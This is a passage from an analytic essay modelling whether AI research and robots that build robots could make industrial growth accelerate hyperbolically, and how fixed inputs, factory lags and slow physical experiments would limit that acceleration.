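where c is a constant. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and shows how designs improve as the stock grows:

dA/dK = (c/s) × A^(−β)

The solution is

A^(1+β) = (1+β) × (c/s) × K + a constant

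The constant on the right stops mattering once K is large. From then on, A^(1+β) grows in proportion to K, so A doubles whenever K has doubled 1+β times. The robot doubling time therefore halves after every 1+β doublings of the stock. (For other values of λ, the number is (1+β)/λ.)

The β in this rule comes from ideas getting harder to find, and the extra 1 comes from researchers having less time per doubling when the stock grows faster. If the stock doubles in six months instead of twelve, researchers have half as long to work during each doubling, so the industry needs twice as many of them.

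The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that growth has already settled into this pattern.

| β | Doublings of the stock before the doubling time halves | Growth of the stock over that period | Length of the second doubling | Time until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.3-fold | 6.7 months | 2.3 years |
| 1 | 2 | 4-fold | 8.5 months | 3.4 years |
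| 3.1 | 4.1 | 17-fold | 10.1 months | 6.4 years |
| 7.2 | 8.2 | 290-fold | 11.0 months | 12.3 years |

This is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The last column is not a prediction, because some physical limit would take effect first, but it shows roughly how quickly growth accelerates. If β is 3.1, the industry grows 13-fold in three years and about 480-fold in five, compared with 8-fold and 32-fold if technology were frozen. Even if β is 7.2, it grows about 70-fold in five years.

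So a high β delays acceleration but doesn't prevent it. This is perhaps the model's most surprising result, since a β of 7.2 seems to suggest that a technology has little room left to improve.

The rate at which designs are improving at the start also matters. If they are improving by only 5% a year when the stock begins to double annually, and β is 3.1, the first halving takes 5.8 doublings instead of 4.1. If AI also raises research effort a thousandfold at that moment, the stock's first doubling takes about four months and ends with designs four times as good. After that, the halvings come every 4.1 doublings again. A permanent thousandfold increase in research has about the same effect as ten extra doublings of the stock, because A^(1+β) depends on research effort multiplied by the stock.

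The same reasoning applies if each AI researcher learns more than a person would from the same robots and experiments. However large that advantage is, it is worth a fixed number of doublings. It would shorten the gap between halvings only if it kept growing as designs improved, which would amount to a lower β.

Consuming part of the output slows growth less than the drop in reinvestment alone would suggest. An industry that reinvests half its output instead of all of it grows half as fast at first. But slower doublings give researchers more time to improve designs before the stock reaches a given size. If β is 3.1, the doubling time at that size is about 1.7 times as long, not twice.

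The assumption that research effort grows in proportion to the stock may be too cautious, because better chips and software would let each computer run more AI researchers. But setting λ to 1 may be too optimistic, since if λ is 0.5 and β stays at 3.1, the doubling time halves only after 8.2 doublings.

### Why robots need less from research than software does

Much of the debate about AI improving itself concerns software, where the condition for acceleration is stricter. Ord explains the usual model. The amount of AI labor is the number of computers multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on them. If the number of computers is fixed, the only way to get more AI researchers is to make the software more efficient. Research effort is then proportional to A, where A is now the efficiency of the software, and the idea production function becomes

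growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, so that r is greater than 1.

Suppose r is 0.32 and λ is 1. When software efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, but keeping up the same pace now takes 8.6 times as much research effort. The next doubling therefore takes 4.3 times as long as the first, and the one after that takes over 18 times as long as the first. A robot industry with the same r could wait for its factories to build 17 times as many computers.

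Machines can build more machines even when nobody has a new idea, so research can expand without relying on its own discoveries. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) makes the same argument about robots that build chip factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so if robot technology also improves, output more than doubles.

Forethought, the research group that published *The Industrial Explosion*, gives rough odds that different kinds of AI research would accelerate progress in AI. It puts them at about 50% for software alone, 65% for designing better chips, and 80% for using robots to produce more chips. The 50% reflects mixed evidence on software, with estimates of r ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These odds leave out regulation and other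 human obstacles. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also consider the case for self-improvement stronger for physical industry than for software.

But a robot industry starts accelerating from a much slower pace than software does. Software can double in efficiency within months, and a company can install it everywhere the same day, while a better robot has to be manufactured. So robots wouldn't necessarily accelerate sooner, even though their condition for acceleration is weaker.

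### Inputs that robots can't multiply

So far, everything the industry needs grows along with the stock. Some inputs don't, such as land, and more machines then have to share the same amount. Economists often model such a fixed factor with a formula in which it always receives the same share of income, φ. Production becomes

dK/dt = s × A × K^(1−φ)

with the fixed amount of land absorbed into the units. Without new ideas, each doubling of the stock now makes the next doubling take 2^φ times as long. If φ is 5%, that is 3.5% longer, and after ten doublings the doubling time is 41% longer than at the start.

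Research has to overcome this drag. Dividing the research equation by the new production equation gives

growth rate of K ∝ K^((1−βφ)/(1+β))

The exponent is positive, and doubling times keep getting shorter, only if r exceeds φ. This is equivalent to βφ < λ, or βφ < 1 when λ = 1.

| β | r | Doublings per halving, φ = 0 | φ = 5% | φ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
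| 3.1 | 0.32 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| 7.2 | 0.14 | 8.2 | 12.8 | never |

In the bottom-right case, r is below φ and each doubling takes longer than the last. A fixed factor therefore makes β matter much more. A technology as hard to improve as corn still accelerates eventually if there is no fixed factor, but slows down if a fixed factor takes 20% of income.

Trammell and Korinek derive a more general condition, which reduces to this one when AI can do all the research and land is the only input that machines can't replace. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, explains that a 2019 proof he coauthored about explosive growth contained an error. Trammell noticed the mistake and supplied a correct proof, and in December 2025 the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found a more elegant one.

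Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, and Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable upward trend. An r of 0.32 is well above that share. They also show that a 5% share would hold growth back only a little even if technology improved at a constant rate. In an economy that depends on human labor, 1% technological growth supports about 1.5% output growth. If machines replace the labor and only land is fixed, the same technological growth supports 20% output growth.

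The weak assumption is that the share stays at 5%. If factories can't substitute other things for copper or energy, these take a growing share of income as they become scarcer, and once the share passes r, growth begins to slow. Trammell and Korinek suggest that the share has stayed low partly because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. An automated industry would have to keep doing this, so some of its research would only keep growth from slowing.

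The first few doublings look manageable. The longer version of Binder's calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), estimates that worse ore deposits would roughly double or triple the capital needed to mine metals such as copper and nickel. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this and the rising cost of other ores would reduce the stock's growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Switching from fossil fuels to solar or nuclear power would have a larger effect, lowering the rate to between 0.45 and 0.50 and lengthening the doubling time from under 11 months to about a year and a half.

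### The time it takes to build a factory

The simple model also assumes that a machine starts producing as soon as its makers have paid for it. But factories take months to build, and this delay matters more as growth speeds up.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, a later installment of the same analysis, illustrates this with an industry whose output becomes useful capital only after a fixed lag, τ. If the industry would grow at the rate a without the lag, its actual growth rate, g, satisfies

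g = a × e^(−gτ)

The lag between installing a factory's materials and starting production hardly affects growth if it is short compared with the doubling time, but if it is long, better designs raise growth only logarithmically. An average lag of three months is realistic for a factory that takes six months to build, since the builders install some of the materials early and some just before the end.

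| Improvement in designs | Doubling time without a lag | Doubling time with a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 14 months |
| 2-fold | 6 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 100-fold | 4 days | 30 days |

The doubling time halves after every 1+β doublings only if the industry also learns to build faster. A three-month lag would barely affect the first one or two halvings, but it would have a larger effect on later ones.

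Ord reaches a similar conclusion about AI with a different argument. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. If the generation time is fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date. Ord thinks economists have neglected this intermediate case because their standard equations go straight from exponential to hyperbolic growth.

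This middle ground seems more likely for robots. In theory, a better design can make a factory cheaper by any factor, but concrete still takes time to harden and someone still has to haul the steel.

### Has A been rising at all?

A more basic problem with applying any measured β to this model is that no one has estimated research productivity in terms of machines built per machine per year.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* contains the closest thing to a historical record. It uses American input-output tables from 1947 onward to calculate how fast the economy could have grown each year if labor had been free and all output had gone into expansion. This maximum growth rate has more than halved in 70 years. By this measure, American industry has become worse at reproducing its own machines, even while its total factor productivity rose substantially.

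Companies adopted more machinery to save labor. A steel mill in 1947 might have employed fifty people where a modern mill employs five, but the modern mill needs far more machinery per ton of steel. That saved money when workers were expensive. If robots make labor nearly free, the older kind of mill expands faster because it needs less machinery for the same output.

The β of 3.1 for the US economy therefore describes progress in a different direction from the one a robot industry would need. It could be too high for that industry, because engineers have had little reason to look for designs that economize on machines, and many easy improvements may remain. Trammell and Korinek point out that full automation would reverse this incentive. Once labor is no longer scarce, it is usually efficient to develop only technology that makes capital more productive.

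But the record could also mean that such designs are hard to find, since machines have always cost money and companies would have been glad to save on them too. A decline in A doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how much research went into raising it.

Some of the gain wouldn't need research. The same analysis estimates that an automated economy could double every four to eight months by using existing technology differently. It could stop building offices, run every factory closer to the standard of the best ones, make machines that wear out sooner but cost less, and bring back labor-intensive methods. In the most ambitious version, a computer program chooses among production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for each of 97 products, and the economy doubles in under five months. The estimates get less reliable as they include more products, because the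 comparison across decades uses inflation-adjusted sales for some products instead of physical quantities such as tons.

Gains of this kind happen once. They would shorten the doubling time by perhaps half and leave the later pace of improvement to β.

### How the published estimates compare

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first take about a year to double, based on two rough calculations. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the worth of its physical capital, so it would take about two years to reproduce itself. They expect better management by AI to shorten that by a factor of two to four, which more than offsets the complications they leave out. In the second calculation, they estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that worked around the clock and matched the best human workers would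 do $240,000 of work a year and earn back its cost in five months. Building new factories quickly would stretch this to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers would bring it back to about one year.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar payback calculation to get a doubling time of six months, but leaves out the cost of new factories. Payback times are an unreliable basis for estimating doubling times because they depend on human wages, so a robot could pay for itself quickly even if robots were slow to build more robots.

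*The AI Industrial Explosion* avoids this problem by using input-output tables. It finds a doubling time of just under 11 months if factories run day and night. Allowing for costlier mining, cleaner energy and construction lags raises this to 14 months, and setting aside a plausible share of output for people to consume raises it to 2.2 years. All these figures assume that technology stays the same. It is encouraging that the results agree with Davidson and Hadshar's, but both use official data about the same American factories, so they could share the same errors.

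Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. For chemicals, hardware and energy, they base this range on learning rates, which measure how many times production must double before the cost of a product halves. For chips, crops and the whole economy, they use β from Bloom and colleagues, which measures how many times research effort must double. Their only figure for robots, a single doubling, comes from the investment company ARK Invest, which doesn't provide the underlying data.

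The two measures give different predictions. If costs fall with cumulative production, every doubling of the stock brings roughly the same improvement, however quickly it happens. If costs fall because of research, a faster doubling brings less improvement because researchers have less time. An estimate based on research evidence should therefore be 1+β doublings, not β. For the whole economy, that is about four doublings instead of the three in their table. For chips, it is 1.2 instead of 0.2, a sixfold difference, which makes the most explosive case much less explosive. If research were the only source of improvement, their range of one to five would become two to six.

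Factories learn from both research and production experience. A company that has built a million robots knows things about its assembly line that it could not have learned in a laboratory. The two effects are hard to separate in past data because production and research usually grew together. To the extent that cost reductions came from production experience, AI researchers would speed them up less, but a fast-growing industry would also lose less from the shortage of research time.

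#### Automating research without robots

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed model of automated research. The model has two feedback loops. In the first, discoveries in one research sector help research in others. Better chips, for example, run more AI researchers, who can improve both chips and software. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

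Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of 5 for chips, so progress could accelerate with little automation. Suppose AI does a fifth of all chip research and no research anywhere else. Doubling the amount of AI labor then raises research effort by a fifth of a doubling. With an r of 5, that doubles chip technology, which doubles the amount of AI labor again. If AI did more than a fifth of chip research, progress would accelerate.

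In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years. Forethought estimates that r for software is around 1. At that value, software by itself would be at the threshold of acceleration, so small contributions from other sectors could be enough to cross it.

A threshold of one-fifth is very low, and it depends on chips improving as readily as they did in the past. If transistor density grew steadily by 20% a year while research effort grew by 7%, r would be about 2.9 and the threshold about 35%. The r of 5 is also based on transistor density, and a chip with twice as many transistors can't necessarily run twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues add bottlenecks to the model and find that the result still holds if automation advances fast enough.

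The model's main limitation for studying an automated industry is that it has no robot sector. Chips and software improve, but there is no separate loop in which robots build more robots. The model therefore can't show how quickly the number of robots would double or how many factory jobs they would have to take over. Adding robots would presumably make explosive growth easier, since production would no longer be limited by the number of workers. It would also add a slow loop to a model whose fastest loops run on software.

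#### Production or research?

Trammell and Korinek's work lets us separate the effects of each kind of automation. If AI automates only research and people still do the physical work, an r of one-third isn't enough for explosive growth. Long-run growth rises from one-third of the population's growth rate to one-half. If the population grows by 1% a year, growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, a change few people would notice.

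Such an economy could still progress rapidly for a time before settling down. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months. An economy could therefore multiply its research effort many times before it ran short of people to build more chips.

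If robots automate only production, growth accelerates far more reliably. Even if technology stops improving, the stock of machines grows exponentially at the rate machines can build more of themselves. Suppose technology improves by 5% a year and adding AI researchers can't speed that up, perhaps because they have to run experiments one after another. The doubling time still halves every 14 years. An industry that starts out doubling every 12 months would double in just over seven months after a decade. This is an example of Ord's middle ground, where growth is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity at any finite date.

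If AI does the research, robots build robots, and no factor is fixed, growth is hyperbolic for any β, as in the simple model. Trammell and Korinek also mention an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that r would be about 0.6 if researchers' average ability hadn't fallen. If AI researchers were all equally able, r might be 0.6 instead of 0.32, and the doubling time would then halve after 2.7 doublings of the stock instead of 4.1.

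Markets might prevent some of this growth. In one family of growth models, companies invest in research to earn profits until a competitor overtakes them. If innovations arrive faster and faster, those profits last for less and less time, so companies stop paying for research before growth can explode. This seems plausible for an industry of many small firms, but not for one with a single owner.

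The strongest disagreement is about how soon full automation would arrive. A summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton economics webinar series, describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI eventually produces explosive growth, but only after about 75 years. They estimate that automation accounts for around half of past growth. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they take over, but output is still limited by the tasks people do, where productivity hardly rises.

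Binder considers this a limited obstacle, because people freed from the automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If humans must handle one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. But 20-fold growth is only 4.3 doublings. With a β of 3.1, the industry would run out of workers about when its doubling time first halved.

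## Would physical experiments hold AI researchers back?

In the growth models so far, more AI researchers always bring faster progress, even if some of them duplicate each other's work. But industrial research also requires physical work. An engineer with an idea for a better gearbox has to make the parts, build a prototype, run it until something breaks, and eventually set up a production line. A million AI researchers might finish the drawings in a minute and then wait months for the test results.

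Experiments can hold research back because there are too few of them or because each one takes too long. An expanding robot industry could fix a shortage by building more laboratories. Slow experiments are harder to fix, because adding laboratories doesn't make each test run faster.

### How long experiments take

Chips are an extreme case. Making a wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory later cuts into chips, can take up to 1,400 steps. This takes 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, according to an article by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, reprinted by EMSNow. Perfecting a new process for mass production takes about 24 weeks. Packaging and testing the chips can add another six weeks, according to a passage from the same article quoted by EmbeddedRelated.

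A new factory takes much longer. SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) gives 18 to 24 months for construction. SemiWiki reports that C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, gives two to three years, plus one or two more to ramp up production, and says there are "no shortcuts". Wei was talking about a possible competitor, Elon Musk's Terafab, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty.

| Step | Time |
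|---|---|
| Making a chip wafer | 12 weeks on average, 14–20 for advanced chips |
| Packaging and testing the chips | Up to 6 weeks |
| Perfecting a new chip process | About 24 weeks |
| Building a chip factory | 18 months to 3 years |
| Ramping up its production | 1–2 years |
| Growing corn outdoors | One season |
| Putting a robot joint through 10 million movements, at one per second | 116 days |

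The last row is a fatigue test, which engineers use to find out when a part wears out or cracks. They can shorten it by moving the joint faster or loading it more heavily, but then the joint heats up more and may fail differently than it would in a factory.

Suppose a team of chip designers spends six weeks studying each result before sending off the next design, which comes back after 18 weeks. AI that did the thinking instantly would cut each round from 24 weeks to 18, making the team only a third faster. Most robot parts are quicker to make than chips. A workshop can often cut a new gear in a few days, but if the gear has to last for years, the fatigue test still takes most of the time.

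### How a bottleneck limits the gain

Suppose a new robot joint takes 100 days to develop, 50 for thinking and 50 for building and testing. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. Making the thinking a thousand times as fast saves only about five more days. Building and testing still take 50 days, so faster thinking alone can't make the project more than twice as fast.

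Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of S, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

which never exceeds 1/(1−f). In Duraisamy's example, AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, and the whole gets done only about 65% faster.

Researchers can sometimes avoid an experiment by thinking harder, so economists use a more general formula. It includes the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking (T) and experiments (E) both start at 1 and matter equally, then

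research effort = [½ × T^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, this gives the same numbers as the robot joint example. The table shows how much research effort grows when thinking increases but the number of experiments stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
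| 0.3 | 1.34-fold | 1.35-fold | 1.35-fold |

If σ is below 1, the gain from extra thinking shrinks toward zero as thinking becomes abundant. Duplicated effort limits progress less, because even with a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers make 1,000 times as much progress.

This kind of bottleneck would nearly eliminate the burst of progress from a sudden increase in AI research. If σ is 0.5 and only the thinking increases a thousandfold, research effort doubles. In the earlier example with a β of 3.1, designs would then improve 1.6-fold in ten years, compared with 11-fold without the bottleneck and 1.4-fold without AI.

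### How much of research would AI have to take over?

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) uses this kind of formula to calculate how much AI could speed up a laboratory with a fixed budget. The calculation assumes that research consists of many tasks, some of which machines already do, and that the laboratory divides its money among them as well as it can. Machines and other non-labor costs account for about a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries.

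Suppose σ is 0.5 and every task that machines now do becomes infinitely productive. The laboratory can spend its whole budget on the remaining human tasks, so it does 1.5 times as much of each. It also no longer waits for the machine tasks, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need microscopes, buildings or materials, progress is only 1.44 times as fast.

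AI helps much more when it takes over tasks that people do now. The table's middle column uses Benjamin Jones's formula for infinitely capable machines. The right column adapts the formula to a laboratory that spends a sixth of its budget on equipment and materials that AI can't improve.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up, all machine tasks improved | Greatest speed-up, half of machine tasks unchanged |
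|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold | 1.44-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 2.25-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold | 18-fold |
| 100% | Unlimited | 36-fold |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible unless AI takes over about half of the human tasks, however capable the AI is. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but they would fall short of a tenfold speed-up if most of the human tasks had to be done outside the datacenter. If AI takes over 80% of the human tasks, it only has to be ten times as productive as today's research machines to reach a tenfold speed-up.

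The right-hand column is more relevant to robots, and even its limits are high. The limits also assume that prices stay fixed. If robots made test equipment ten times cheaper, the same budget would pay for many more experiments.

The results depend on σ, which measures how well thinking can replace experiments, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Benjamin Jones cites his earlier work with Ahmadpoor, which instead estimated how well people on a team can replace each other in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Those estimates were below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field.

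Benjamin Jones also argues from experience that computers can invert the matrix for a large statistical analysis in a minute, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't progressed anywhere near that much faster. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is good evidence that narrow tools leave bottlenecks, but weaker evidence about AI researchers, because they could choose the hypotheses too.

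### Automating the remaining tasks

Laboratories automate tasks gradually, so the speed of automation also matters. Clancy explains a model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones using the staircase of technology, in which each step takes twice as much work as the one below. Suppose every research task is essential, and machines take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year. People move from the automated tasks to the others, so if the population grows by 0.7% a year, the number of people working on each remaining task grows by 3% a year. That number doubles every 23 years, as the next step requires, so civilization climbs one step in that time.

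Progress is faster than the one step per century that people could manage alone, but it doesn't accelerate, even when machines do 99% of the work. Its speed depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, not on how many they already do, so progress accelerates only if automation speeds up or finishes.

Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks, but this also depends on automation advancing fast enough. That condition is demanding because the tasks that remain longest are presumably the hardest to automate.

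*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how quickly this might happen across the whole economy. It calls the slowest tasks weak links and sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.3. At that value, if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%. With σ at 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple.

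The 18% figure is calculated with everything else held fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, output would rise by about 79% instead. That is still a modest gain from infinite productivity, but the difference shows how much the gain depends on whether resources can move to the bottleneck.

In their full model, research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of production, so automating factories automates laboratories too. They consider two cases:

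- If machines keep improving relative to workers as they have in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Both cases rely on past rates of automation, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation in American business happened at only half the measured rate, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

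Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than the model allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Whether weak links would hold back a robot industry depends on which links are weak. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing jobs such as looking after a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sports and rewiring an old building. Of these, only rewiring resembles work needed to build more robots. A robot industry might therefore have no permanent human bottleneck, even if the wider economy does.

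But a fatigue test is slow because the joint has to make its ten million movements, and it would still have to make them if every human task were automated.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) describes a project to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

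At any given time, a project can therefore use only so much research effort. Standard growth models have no such limit, so in them more effort always speeds up progress. Better tools, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, can raise the limit. For example, software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets a project use more of them at once. An accurate simulator of a production line would let engineers test many changes at once.

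Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the limit rises as fast as research effort, standard models still hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without continuing to raise it.

Nobody knows which case is most realistic. Trammell thinks the limit usually rose fast enough in the past that a shortage of researchers was the bigger problem. That pattern may not hold for AI, which could expand the research workforce far faster than any company has before. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. A test for robotics would need to include hardware.

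Running more experiments at once can save time. Suppose engineers want to find which of 1,000 possible thicknesses is the thinnest that lets a robot arm survive a 12-week test. With one prototype at a time, they can test the middle thickness, discard half the possibilities, and repeat. With more prototypes in each round, they can discard more than half each time and finish in fewer rounds.

| Prototypes per round | Rounds | Prototypes in total | Total time |
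|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 120 weeks |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 36 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 24 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 12 weeks |

The first few extra prototypes save a lot of time, but going from two rounds to one takes 16 times as many prototypes. The job takes at least 12 weeks, however many prototypes are built. Most designs also have many features that affect one another, so even 999 prototypes cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

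### Can AI get around the wait?

#### Simulation

Simulation replaces physical tests with computation, which AI researchers can run in parallel. If a project needs ten rounds of prototypes and simulation can replace eight of them, the project takes a fifth of the time. Speeding it up further would require a simulator good enough to replace one of the last two rounds.

A simulator is least reliable for new materials and unusual designs, because engineers have the fewest measurements to check it against. Those are also the designs most likely to bring large improvements. But physical tests can improve the simulator, so each one may make many later tests unnecessary. If simulators improve along with robots, they are an example of the parallelization technology that Trammell describes.

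Chip designers have used simulation for decades, so the β of 0.2 for chips already includes what they gained from it. To do better than that, AI would have to improve simulators faster than people did.

#### Choosing experiments better

AI researchers could read every earlier test report and discard designs that are likely to fail, rather than test designs at random as in Kortum's model. If good designs are rare, and AI researchers can reject nine out of ten bad ones without rejecting any good ones, each physical test would be almost ten times as likely to find a good design.

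This makes thinking a partial substitute for experiments, so it raises σ. Clancy considers this substitution the critical assumption in the debate. If scientists can make as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and much more analysis, automating the analysis is nearly as good as automating everything. Clancy thinks they can't do this for a large share of research tasks.

Physical experiments would probably hold AI researchers back more in some technologies than in others. Engineers can use good physical theory to calculate whether a beam will bend, so they can do most of the useful work before anyone cuts the steel. Wear, corrosion and the feel of a cable sliding into a connector are much harder to calculate.

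#### Laboratories that robots run

Using robots to run a laboratory around the clock instead of 40 hours a week roughly quadruples its operating hours to 168 a week, a useful but one-time gain.

Such a laboratory might have the same problem as chip factories, which run day and night with machines doing most of the work, but still take about three months to finish a wafer. According to EmbeddedRelated, wafers spend most of that time waiting in front of machines. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling fab cycle times* calculates the total by dividing the number of batches in the factory by the number finished each month. If a factory contains 12,000 batches and finishes 4,000 a month, each batch takes three months on average.

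Jobs wait because the machines are so expensive that factories keep them busy. In the simplest queueing model, a job takes ten times as long as its processing alone, counting the wait, when the machine is busy 90% of the time, and twice as long when it is busy half the time. Real factories control their queues better than this model assumes, so the difference would be smaller. According to EmbeddedRelated, a factory could still cut the time to near the minimum by producing less.

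No chip company would leave costly machines idle just to reduce the time experiments spend waiting for them. A robot industry that could build such machines cheaply might, at least in the factories it used for research. More equipment can therefore shorten each experiment as well as allow more of them, but it can't shorten them further once the waiting time is gone.

#### Building more laboratories

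In the simple model of robots building robots, research effort grows in proportion to the stock of machines. A shortage of experiments doesn't change this if the industry devotes a constant share of its machines to laboratories. Thinking and experiments then both double whenever the stock doubles, so research effort doubles too. The robot doubling time still halves after every 1+β doublings, even if σ is very low.

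The industry loses most of the head start from AI. If σ is 0.5 and experiments are scarce at first, a thousandfold increase in thinking is worth only about one extra doubling of the stock instead of ten.

The length of each experiment is a bigger problem because adding laboratories doesn't shorten it. If β is 3.1, designs must improve by about 18% during each doubling of the stock for acceleration to continue. That seems achievable in the first year. After a little under five years, the stock would be doubling every three months, about the time it takes to make one wafer, and designs would have to improve by about 18% in that time.

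Suppose slow experiments prevent designs from improving by more than 20% a year, however many researchers and laboratories there are. The industry would then grow about 170-fold in five years, compared with 480-fold without the limit and 32-fold with no improvement in designs. After five years, the industry would be doubling in a little over five months, compared with about three months without the limit.

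Slow experiments would reduce acceleration much more than production. Robots would keep building more robots while researchers wait for results, and each successful design would speed up a larger industry. With a limit of 20%, the doubling time would still halve about every four years. It would fall faster if better robots also built prototypes faster, since that would raise the limit.

### What AI research has achieved so far

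Benjamin Jones predicted in 2025 that extremely capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is cognitive. He predicted more modest gains in fields that depend heavily on experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. The evidence from 2026 supports the prediction for mathematics, but less so for software.

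djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, so the recent pace is 16 times as fast. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof as soon as someone has written it.

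This is the clearest sign yet that AI can greatly speed up research, but we can't learn much about β from it. The count doesn't measure how much AI research effort went into the proofs. Bursts of progress are also fastest at the start, so six months is too short to show how long this one will last.

Software needs no laboratory either, but AI has raised its output much less than it has raised coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. By Amdahl's law, a 180% increase in coding would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%.

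That calculation is only a rough guide because it uses the largest reported increase in coding. But it suggests that physical experiments are not the only bottleneck. Developers also have to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works for users. AI may take over more of these tasks, and the software results come from earlier models than those available in December 2026. The mathematics results may also look better partly because a famous open problem already has a precise goal, while a company has to work out what its customers want.

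There is much less evidence from physical industry. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI research has sped up the development of better chips, materials or factory machines in a way comparable to the count of mathematical problems. SemiWiki reports that TSMC uses AI to improve scheduling, equipment efficiency and manufacturing processes, which raises output and shortens production times. It also reports that TSMC's newest generation of chips should have 45% higher output in its first year than the previous one. But TSMC is starting up five phases of factories for those chips in one year, so the increase can't be attributed to AI research.

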